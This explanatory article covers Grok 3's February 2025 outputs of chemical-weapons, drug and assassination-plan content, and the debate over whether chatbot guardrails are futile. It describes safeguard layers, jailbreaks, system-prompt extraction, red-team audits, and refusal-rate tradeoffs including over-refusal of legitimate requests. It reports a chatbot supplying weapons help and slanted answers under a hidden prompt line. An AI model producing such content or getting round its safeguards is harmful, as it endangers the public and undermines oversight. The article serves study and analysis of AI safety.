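# Grok's disclosure of dangerous content and the debate over whether chatbot guardrails are futile

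## How a chatbot is made to refuse, and what counts as a failure

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI. In February 2025, users of a new version, Grok 3, published conversations in which it appeared to give instructions for chemical weapons, drugs and killings. Companies that run chatbots build in guardrails, also called safeguards, to prevent such answers, and the episode added to the debate over whether they are worth having. People who call guardrails futile may mean that they can never be complete, that they do not slow anyone down, or that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other two.

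"Guardrail" is a broad term. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to keep people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The model is the trained program that produces the text. A deployed chatbot consists of the model and the software around it, and much of the guardrail is in that software.

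### One request, layer by layer

A nursing student, a crime novelist and someone planning to poison a person may all ask a chatbot the same question about a toxin, in the same words.

Before the question reaches the model, the operator's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply to every conversation. xAI describes putting its refusal policy there in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The policy instructs Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm. xAI found that this greatly reduced the share of harmful requests Grok answered, because the model reasoned through the policy before replying. A system prompt is also easy to change because the model doesn't have to be retrained. But xAI concedes that a model often has too little context to tell malice from curiosity,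 so the policy would probably not stop Grok from answering the toxin question if it were asked without explanation.

The next layer is the model's own training. A model that has only learned from large quantities of text has broad knowledge and no particular habit of withholding it, so developers train it to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual methods in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Developers show the model examples of good refusals to imitate, then reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by other AI systems applying written principles. This training also affects how the model responds to requests that nobody wrote a rule for. According to the report, current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place.

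Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training text. But most of the biology useful to a weapon-maker is also useful to a vaccine laboratory, and a model can sometimes piece together the missing information from the harmless material that remains.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes refusal training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The paper also says that separate classifiers are now standard for frontier models, the most capable of their time. A classifier is a second model that reads what goes into the chatbot, or what comes out, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. An input classifier reads only the question, while an output classifier also reads the answer, so it can catch a dangerous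 reply to an innocent-looking question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fairly elaborate version. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model matches the reply to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. This classifier can pause the answer partway through while a separate check runs. The toxin question would therefore trigger the first check, and whether the reply was blocked would depend on how much practical detail it contained.

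Classifiers assess one conversation at a time, so they can miss harm that shows only across many conversations or accounts. Companies monitor accounts to catch it. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, describes condensing individual interactions into summaries and analysing those to find patterns that look like abuse only in aggregate. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. It may then restrict the user to a more limited version of the model or close the account. Monitoring can distinguish a novelist's single question from a month of persistent probing, but it is slow and may act after some answers have gone out. OpenAI also calls it a coarse tool in fields where the same work can serve defence or attack, so the company runs programmes that give vetted researchers a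 more permissive configuration.

Not every product has every layer. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists safety training and system prompts as general measures, but it lists runtime filters for topics such as biological and chemical weapons only on "some deployment surfaces". The same question about a toxin could therefore be checked by a filter in one Grok product but not in another.

### Jailbreaks

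A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails are meant to withhold. The US Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no generative AI system now in use is immune to misuse and that these systems cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. Jailbreaks exploit this difficulty. Developers look for them by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking their own system or paying or inviting others to do it.

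Most of the worry concerns universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI defines as jailbreaks that succeed across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. One answer rarely completes a dangerous project. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that someone pursuing a biological or chemical weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single leaked reply than about a reusable method. It expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of the present kind, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

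Developers usually report robustness as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden help. A low rate can mislead because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since some people learn from their failures and others repeat the same mistake, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI runs one test that a model passes only if it resists every attack in a series. It is also why the layers of protection have to work together, since a hundred attempts from one account leave a trail that a single attempt does not.

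### Three different failures

Press reports tend to use "jailbroken" for any chatbot that produced something alarming. That runs together three events with different causes.

In the simplest case, the model answers a harmful request without the user having to get around any safeguard. xAI acknowledges that versions of Grok before Grok 4 would facilitate serious criminal activity. The company reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests, but a forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, called that claim dubious because the model did not refuse direct requests about a chemical weapon. The post acknowledged that this might be intentional, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) does let the company's models answer otherwise restricted requests when the information is readily available, for example through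 an internet search. The lack of a refusal can therefore be an oversight or a policy, and readers can't tell which from the transcript alone.

A refusal is bypassed when the model declines a plain request but complies once someone wraps it in a jailbreak. To measure this, a tester must first confirm that the model refuses the plain request. Otherwise the tester may credit the jailbreak with answers the model would have given anyone. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test that includes this step, checking whether jailbreaks cause the model to answer requests it would previously have refused. The difference between a bypassed refusal and a missing one matters to the futility debate because a bypass shows how strong a guardrail is. If the model never refused the request, its answer shows only that its maker did not build a guardrail for that request, or did not build it well.

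A model may also comply with a request but give a wrong or useless answer, such as a plausible-looking recipe that does not work. OpenAI looks for this when it grades jailbreaks. Once testers show that an attack gets past the policy, they check how much of the model's ability survived it. OpenAI also relays an observation by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, that replies other than refusals can vary substantively in risk. Some replies that appear to comply contain nothing of substance, and SecureBio's test counts those as "soft" refusals.

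A screenshot is poor evidence for telling these cases apart. Penligent, which sells security products, gives a sensible list of what published jailbreaks tend to leave out, including the system prompt, the number of attempts, and whether the output was technically correct. Technical correctness is the hardest of these for the public to check, because few readers can judge a chemical synthesis and those who can have good reason not to publish corrections. Even correct instructions may add little to what a library or search engine supplies. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other means that person has.

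### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a developer can repair these failures depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Users accessed Grok 3 this way. Every request passes through whatever system prompt and classifiers the operator has in place, and the operator can change them, or switch the model off, without anyone's cooperation.

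Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, after the model's release. At launch, a classifier had diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which required no installation by users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut those diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. The nonprofit SecureBio reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that companies modify safeguards after release. A published jailbreak may therefore stop working within days, and a favourable test result can become outdated just as quickly.

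Anyone can download and alter the files of an open-weight model. Its maker can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working on other people's machines, and the maker has no accounts to ban. Classifiers are separate programs, so a person running the model privately can leave them out. The effects of refusal training are contained in the files, but the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, rapidly undid them. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is somewhat harder to undo, though a determined user can supply some of the missing material.

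Even when a developer hosts its own model, a patch can't remove text that users have already copied. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that developers who patch one vulnerability after another can push a model into over-refusal, where it declines legitimate requests such as ordinary medical questions.

### Two error rates

A guardrail can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a legitimate one. Anthropic and most of the field call the first a false negative and the second a false positive. Neither rate means much alone, because a chatbot that refused every request would have no false negatives, and one that refused none would have no false positives.

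SecureBio's test measures both. OpenAI gives the results for two of its models with safeguards in place. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests SecureBio had designated for refusal and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. If 100 of 10,000 biology requests were harmful, those rates would produce the following results, rounded to whole requests.

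| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (of 100) | 34 | 17 |
| Legitimate requests refused (of 9,900) | 99 | 465 |

The newer model answers 17 fewer harmful requests and refuses 366 more legitimate ones. The figure of 100 harmful requests is invented. Harmful requests probably make up a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, which would mean even more legitimate refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the 17 answers could have led to and what the 366 people needed, which the two percentages don't measure.

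Developers choose how many harmless requests to block in order to catch harmful ones. Anthropic describes a deliberate safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless but that its classifier blocks anyway. It chose a wider margin on cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1 because that model was more capable. Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other. Anthropic retrained its biology filter to try to block fewer legitimate requests while still catching the harmful ones. xAI's published condition for release is that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, but it gave no matching limit for refusals of benign queries.

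Comparing companies by their own figures is risky. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests on an internal cybersecurity test and refused none of the benign ones. xAI wrote that test, and its subject and requests differ from those behind the SecureBio figures for OpenAI's models, which look far worse.

### Two meanings of censorship

People who object to guardrails often call them censorship, a word that covers two practices a chatbot could adopt independently. One is withholding technical help with serious harm, such as producing a nerve agent, and the other is suppressing or slanting political opinions.

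xAI and Anthropic test their chatbots for political bias separately from weapons risks. To measure bias, xAI asked Grok 4 mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and had another model score the difference in tone from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). Grok 4 averaged 0.36. That score doesn't measure whether Grok 4 would explain how to make a weapon, which xAI tested with different questions. Anthropic compares Claude's answers to prompts from opposing viewpoints to measure bias, and tests weapons risks with government and industry partners.

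The suspicion that safety refusals lead to political bias has some basis, because both can be produced with the same tools. xAI used Grok 4's system prompt both to carry the refusal policy and to reduce political bias, and an operator with other aims could write a few lines there to increase it. xAI publishes the system prompts of its consumer products, so outsiders can read those instructions. They cannot inspect refusal training directly, so they have to infer from the model's answers what it was trained to withhold.

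## February 2025: Grok 3 is released and users publish what it told them

xAI had sold Grok as an unusually permissive chatbot since its launch in November 2023. In the launch post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. It also undertook to develop "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". On paper, then, xAI wanted a chatbot that was relaxed about awkward questions and strict about dangerous ones.

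According to The Independent's *Elon Musk's new AI bot will help you make cocaine*, Musk promoted Grok with a screenshot of a joking guide to making cocaine and called the chatbot "based", internet slang for unapologetic.

In 2024 Adversa AI, a company that sells red-teaming of AI systems, tested Grok alongside five other chatbots. Grok did worst on a request for bomb-making instructions. *Study reveals Grok chatbot will detail illicit acts* reported that one kind of jailbreak obtained the instructions from both Grok and a model from the French company Mistral, but that Grok also supplied them without a jailbreak. Grok apparently had no working guardrail against that request. The problem persisted into January 2025, when X users pointed out that Grok would explain how to make explosives at home.

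### The release and Adversa's findings

xAI released Grok 3 late on Monday 17 February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). At the livestreamed launch, its researchers said they had trained the model with 10 to 15 times as much computing power as Grok 2. Musk called it a "maximally truth seeking AI", even where the truth conflicts with what he described as political correctness, The American Bazaar reported. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, noted that Musk links this quality to Grok having fewer guardrails than some of its competitors.

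The link makes some sense for political and social questions, where a cautious chatbot may avoid a true answer because it would offend someone. But a chatbot can decline to help with a killing without stating anything false.

Adversa AI published its results on Grok 3 the next day. It had repeated a simple experiment it had already run on other models, using several jailbreak techniques to ask about explosives, drugs and similar subjects. Its write-up, *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming*, reported that every approach worked. Tangermann's *Researchers Find Elon Musk’s New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking* reported that three out of four did. Adversa's write-up describes only three approaches, so the accounts may differ because it leaves out the one that failed.

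According to Tangermann, models from OpenAI and Anthropic withstood all four techniques, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, withstood none. Adversa AI cautioned that its test was "not an exhaustive ranking", and four techniques are too few to rank models exhaustively. But at least one of the successful jailbreaks was already publicly known, so xAI could have tried it before the release.

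Adversa also extracted Grok 3's system prompt. Its chief executive, Alex Polyakov, told Tangermann that this was "a different level of risk" because the prompt would help attackers plan further jailbreaks. But xAI's cofounder and chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said a few days later that he was glad the company kept its prompts open to users.

### The weekend of 22 February

Ordinary users soon reported similar results. On 22 February, one posted about a conversation in which Grok had explained how to make several illegal drugs and then chemical weapons. The user complained that the Grok team had ignored private messages, and resolved to make the conversation trend until the company paid attention. Other users shared answers about 3D-printed firearms and improvised weapons, according to The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’*, which collected many of the posts.

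Linus Ekenstam's posts became the best-known part of the episode. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described him as the cofounder of a company that makes sales software and a self-described "AI evangelist". He wrote that Grok was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for making chemical weapons, and that one compound could kill millions of people. On 24 February, he posted that he had asked Grok to assassinate Musk and received several plans with "high success potential". He said Grok had also given him similar plans against other prominent people.

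Ekenstam said in a video that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI. They wanted the company to take some things down or "just turn it off", at least temporarily. xAI could have done either, because it hosted Grok 3 itself.

xAI kept Grok running. VentureBeat reported that, according to Ekenstam, the company added guardrails after the outcry. He said it was "still possible to work around some of it", although the initial triggers now seemed to be working. His remark directly supports the claim that guardrails cannot be complete. It also counts somewhat against the claim that they do not slow anyone down, since by his account some requests that had worked before the patch no longer did. Nobody measured how much extra effort the patch required, and a determined user may have needed very little.

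Some onlookers approved of the answers or were unconcerned by them because they thought the information would spread anyway. Paul Roetzer, founder of the training company Marketing AI Institute, was alarmed. In *Grok 3 Just Shook Up AI (And May Have Gone Too Far)*, he argued that xAI appeared to have let the public do its red-teaming, and that its willingness to release the least restricted model was a competitive advantage. He inferred the public red-teaming from the order of events. xAI had published no model card for Grok 3, so outsiders could not tell what the company had tested before the release. xAI did write in a risk framework dated August 2025 that public scrutiny on X speeds up its discovery of risks.

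### Whether the instructions were correct, and whether anyone used them

Nobody has publicly established that the chemical-weapons instructions would have worked. The Daily Dot and VentureBeat relayed what users said about the answers, and neither reported that a chemist had checked the instructions. Ekenstam could see that they were long and detailed, but that did not make them correct. One user reported that Grok then devised a chemical weapon of its own, which might have reflected real ability in chemistry or might have been made up. xAI had warned in its 2023 launch post that Grok could generate false information.

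There is also no public evidence that anyone acted on the answers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a person planning an attack would have no reason to post the transcript. Most of the people who posted were trying to raise an alarm, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what other users did with the same access.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* includes AI-generated explanations of why each report counts as an incident. One explanation classifies the harm as realised because Grok generated chemical weapons instructions and a developer showed them publicly. By that standard, publishing a transcript establishes harm even if the instructions in it are useless.

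The posts also don't show how often users had to get around a refusal. The Daily Dot mentions an "easy jailbreak" in one case and describes Grok as giving its answers about firearms "happily". xAI later admitted that versions before Grok 4 would facilitate serious crimes, which suggests that at least some of these users met no refusal.

### Holistic AI's audit

The users' posts were anecdotes, and Holistic AI, a London firm that sells security and compliance services, tried to measure the problem. Its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* used 37 known jailbreak prompts from the firm's own datasets and from published security research. The firm ran them in Grok 3's "Think" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, to compare it with two other reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1. An AI model sorted the replies into safe and unsafe, and human reviewers checked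 the sorting.

Grok 3 blocked one of the 37 prompts, DeepSeek R1 blocked 12, and OpenAI's o1 blocked all 37. Adversa's smaller test had also found OpenAI's models much stronger than Grok 3 and R1, but it put R1 slightly behind Grok 3.

| | Adversa AI: techniques withstood (of 4) | Holistic AI: jailbreak prompts blocked (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 37 (o1) |

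Thirty-seven prompts is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. If the prompts were a random draw from all known jailbreaks, the 95% confidence interval for the share blocked would run from almost zero to about 14% for Grok 3, and would start at about 18% for R1. For o1, which blocked every prompt, the interval would start at about 90%, so its true failure rate could be roughly one in ten. But Holistic AI did not draw its prompts at random. Variants of the same trick tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

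Because the test used known jailbreaks, its scores show whether a developer had prepared for attacks already in circulation, and xAI evidently had not prepared well. The scores are less informative about new attacks. Holistic AI's next audit found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted every jailbreak attempt, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025). When the better models score 100%, such a test can identify a weak model but cannot rank the strong ones.

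Holistic AI also gave results for R1 and o1 on a set of 237 prompts, which appears to include the 37 jailbreaks. If it does, R1 gave unsafe replies to 25 of the 37 jailbreaks but to only 2 of the other 200 prompts, while o1 gave unsafe replies to none of the jailbreaks and 5 of the others. R1's guardrails therefore mostly worked until someone used a jailbreak. Grok 3 might have shown the same pattern, or it might have answered many harmful requests without a jailbreak. Holistic AI could not run the wider test on Grok 3 because xAI had not yet opened the model to outside software, so Holistic AI left those entries in its comparison blank.

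The firm had a commercial interest in the result. It ran the audit on a platform it sells, recommended regular use of that platform as a remedy, and ended by inviting readers to book a demonstration. This interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though Adversa, which sells a competing service, had already reached a similar conclusion about Grok 3.

### The draft framework of 20 February

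xAI was writing rules for dangerous requests while all this was going on. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, it had been one of sixteen companies to promise the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for evaluating severe risks. On 19 February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, listed xAI among the companies that had not kept every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). xAI's draft risk management framework bears the date of the following day, and xAI had dated an earlier version 10 February, a week before it released Grok 3.

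In the draft, xAI said it would apply "heightened safeguards" when users asked Grok for step-by-step instructions for mass violence. It also intended to build in adequate safeguards before making a model generally available. Both applied only to future models "not currently in development". Grok 3 was already public, so the draft did not cover it and xAI did not breach the draft that weekend, although the company had described the danger in writing.

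Even if the draft had covered Grok 3, it would have dealt with only some of what users posted. It focused on requests that carried a real risk of more than one hundred deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That would include the chemical-weapons answers as Ekenstam described them, but not drug recipes or most plans to kill a single person. The draft also made an exception for readily available information, which xAI kept in its later framework. Applying that exception to Ekenstam's case would have required comparing Grok's instructions with what a search engine would have supplied, and nobody made such a comparison public.

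The draft was vague about how xAI would meet its aims. It listed refusal training and input and output filters among the measures that xAI "may potentially utilize". For six tests of hazardous knowledge and skill, it gave the limit as "X%" with an example beside it. The example for a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons was 65%, which would be a strict limit, since OpenAI's older GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. But none of the six tests consisted of asking the model for help with an attack and recording whether it refused, which is roughly what the users on X had done. The draft did separately commit xAI to having internal and outside red teams attack Grok's safeguards.

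In a clause relevant to the call to turn Grok off, xAI committed to temporarily shutting down a system if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. The shutdown would last until xAI had a more targeted response. A working patch would have qualified. Whether a shutdown was ever warranted depends again on how accurate the instructions were and how much they would have helped someone cause harm.

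xAI had promised an updated version within three months. It missed the resulting deadline of 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the Midas Project's findings. The framework that xAI later published carries the date 20 August 2025.

### The instruction that shielded Musk and Trump

A separate dispute over Grok 3's political answers broke out the same weekend, after users asked who deserved the death penalty and Grok named Donald Trump and, in some conversations, Musk. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure". In response, xAI added a line to the system prompt to keep Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

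By 23 February users had found another line in the prompt, an instruction to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin confirmed that it was genuine. As Nolan reported, Babuschkin told users that an employee had added it without asking for confirmation, that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had played no part. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

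Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. The Decoder relayed an explanation that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went live. Weak review would also matter for weapons requests, because xAI later put Grok 4's refusal policy in the system prompt. An employee who could insert a political instruction unnoticed could presumably weaken a safety instruction the same way.

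Many accounts combined the two disputes. VentureBeat compared Grok's protection of Musk with its apparent willingness to help with weapons of mass destruction and asked whether xAI had sacrificed public safety for "personal image control". The question about the company's priorities was fair, but the comparison made it easy to treat all restrictions on Grok alike, when people were asking xAI to remove one and add others. The OECD monitor also covered both disputes in one entry. Its summary opens with the chemical-weapons instructions, but its AI-generated reason for calling the combined event an incident mentions only the suppression of criticism.

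xAI's two repairs also differed in how easily outsiders could check them. Anyone who could read the system prompt could see the line about Musk and Trump and confirm that it had gone. For the chemical-weapons patch, the public had Ekenstam's word that it partly worked, and the only way to check was to ask Grok for the instructions again.

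## 2025: The argument that frontier models cannot be censored

The argument that nobody can censor a frontier model is older than Grok 3. Its best-known advocate is the anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, who publishes ways around the guardrails of one new model after another. OpenAI released GPT-4o on the morning of 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak about four hours later. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), Pliny hoped jailbreaks would make people realise that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors".

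Pliny made a fuller case in December 2025 on a technology podcast, in a conversation preserved in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025). Other people have argued parts of the same case, often for different reasons. Put together, it has five premises:

1. People have jailbroken every frontier model so far.
2. The dangerous information is already public.
3. Open-weight models, whose guardrails anyone can remove, follow close behind the best hosted models.
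4. Guardrails burden honest users.
5. Society can prevent harm better in the physical world, through control of materials, policing and preparedness.

The record of jailbreaks supports the claim that guardrails can never be complete. The availability of public information and open-weight models affects whether guardrails slow anyone down, since a person who is refused may be able to use those instead. The burden on honest users and the promise of physical controls are relevant to whether guardrails do more harm than good. Pliny made all of these arguments except the claim that the information is already public, which came mainly from onlookers to the Grok 3 episode.

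### The record of jailbreaks

The podcast's host, Leo Laporte, asked whether there was any AI that Pliny could not jailbreak. Pliny answered "Not yet" and said that it had taken a day at most each time. Laporte said that his colleague Steve Gibson had concluded from Pliny's work that there was no sense in even attempting AI safety. Another panellist, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, compared guardrails to a demand in 1470s Italy that the Pope censor printing plates before they left the press. Jarvis argued that a press is a general machine and that nobody can anticipate everything people will print on it.

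Other evidence mostly supports Pliny's view. In June 2026, Schneier reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got around the model's restrictions on cyberattacks almost at once. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that his team had broken every system it tested. Theorists have also published formal proofs that no filter can catch everything.

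Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a more practical reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model often lacks the context that determines whether a capability is harmful. Someone planning to steal passwords from a company's staff might ask a model to summarise public profiles, then to pick out likely recipients, then to write a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests. The malicious purpose exists only in the attacker's plan for combining the answers, so no single request gives the model a reason to refuse. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

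This objection is stronger than a list of successful jailbreaks because better refusal training would not resolve it. But it applies best to harms assembled from innocent parts. A request for help producing a nerve agent is suspicious in almost any context, which gives a classifier much more evidence to use.

This difference appears to be large. Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other harmful content. Pliny's favourite check is to ask for an illegal drug recipe, because it is easy to tell whether the model has complied. Quick success on that test shows that someone has got past the general guardrails, but it is weak evidence about whether they could get past the stronger ones that some companies put around biology.

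The time needed has also risen, for some models from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributed the gains to engineering work, and found that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Some companies had trained their models on Pliny's published jailbreaks, and Pliny found those models "a little harder" to break with a single message, although a few more steps usually worked.

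So guardrails are incomplete, and some are far less incomplete than others. Most of the disagreement is about what follows.

### From "breakable" to "pointless"

Many people slide from "someone can break every guardrail" to "guardrails achieve nothing". A rough formula shows what the second statement would require:

harm prevented = people who would misuse the model × share whom the guardrail stops × share of those who cannot get equal help elsewhere × harm each would have done with that help

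A jailbreak shows that the share of people the guardrail stops is below 100%, but the guardrail achieves nothing only if one of the four terms is zero. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse a chatbot, 40 get past its guardrail, and 50 of the other 60 find the same help in an open-weight model. The guardrail has failed 90% of the time but has still stopped ten people. These numbers are invented, and the ten might all have been too idle or incompetent to do harm, but the 40 who got past the guardrail don't prove that it was useless.

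Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended this kind of partial protection soon after the Grok 3 weekend. In *Grok Grok* (2025), he called the model trivial to jailbreak but pointed out that xAI could fix a hosted model quickly and withdraw it in a true emergency. He expected the company's patches to make jailbreaking at least somewhat harder. He admitted that this still left time for someone to do real damage, and could only hope that nobody would.

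A hosted model can in principle be repaired, but how much that helps depends on whether the repair covers more than the exact wording of the jailbreaks in circulation. Pliny told the podcast that many jailbreaks still worked a year after publication once someone had changed a few words, sometimes on models from companies Pliny had never tested before.

The friction that guardrails add matters most for people who won't persist. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a forum post about Grok's next version, expressed the most concern about users in crisis who ask about harming themselves, and argued that resistance to jailbreaks at least adds some friction for them. A person in crisis may stop at the first refusal. One commenter replied that refusals have almost nothing to do with the risk of human extinction.

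Guardrails are usually compared to household locks, which people still use even though a skilled person can pick most of them. Spam filters are a closer comparison because they also classify text, and they too sometimes block harmless text or let harmful text through. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email filters as a better defence against phishing than restrictions on what a chatbot will write. Those filters also miss some phishing emails, so letting some harm through can't be enough to make a defence pointless, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that it is. They write that they are "not against model alignment" and that it can create friction against casual attackers. An earlier essay on their site, *AI safety is not a model property*, also rejected the idea that aligning models is useless.

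Guardrails differ from door locks and spam filters in several ways. A burglar has to pick each lock separately, but anyone can copy a published jailbreak, so one person's discovery can help thousands. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time, whereas one missed request could in principle contribute to a mass killing, and a high average catch rate would then be little consolation. Guardrails also tend to stop the wrong people first, because casual attackers give up sooner than determined ones. And the information a chatbot withholds may already be publicly available, unlike the contents of a locked house.

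### Information that is already public

Some people who saw the Grok 3 posts took that last view, that the disclosure makes no difference, which amounts to saying that guardrails are futile. Others, as Mowshowitz noted, welcomed the answers. Their position is that access is good in itself, which is a different claim from saying that guardrails are futile.

The argument predates chatbots. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applied only to people who had knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. This precedent counts against a government ban on information,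 but it is a weaker argument against a company choosing not to supply the instructions itself. A bookshop may likewise decline to stock a bomb manual that is legal to own.

A company accused of weak guardrails may also find the argument useful. In 2026 a US government order over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it made a specific comparison that others could check, which few of the people who called Grok's answers public knowledge had done.

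The main reply is that a chatbot can act as a tutor who assembles scattered facts, fits them to the person's circumstances and corrects mistakes. An expert quoted by the British defence think tank RUSI, in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, said that Grok's information takes away "the mystery of lab work". People who had assumed they needed special facilities might now think otherwise, which in the expert's view widens the pool of potential users. The forum post about Grok 4 compared the model to a chemist and an explosives expert available to anyone with $30.

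OpenAI's hypothesis that a weapon-maker would need repeated troubleshooting rests on the same idea. If the idea is right, a chatbot may help an attacker even when every fact it gives is public. But this assumes the chatbot is a competent tutor, which remains unproven for Grok 3. Confident but wrong advice may waste an attacker's time or injure the attacker. Researchers have since run trials to measure directly how much chatbots help.

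If a search engine supplies the same information just as easily, a chatbot's refusal does little to hinder either an attacker or an honest chemist. People who rely on public availability therefore can't easily argue both that guardrails withhold nothing of value and that they deprive people of something important. They could reply that the chatbot is much more convenient than the alternatives, but that concedes most of the case for the tutor.

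### Open-weight models

Pliny's strongest argument is that if a company did stop most jailbreaks, a serious attacker would switch to an open-weight model and train it further for the malicious task. Guardrails on hosted models then start to look like a "fruitless endeavor in terms of real, actual safety". Pliny conceded that this might change if the leading companies were far enough ahead of open models to keep control. Much of the argument therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones, which can be measured.

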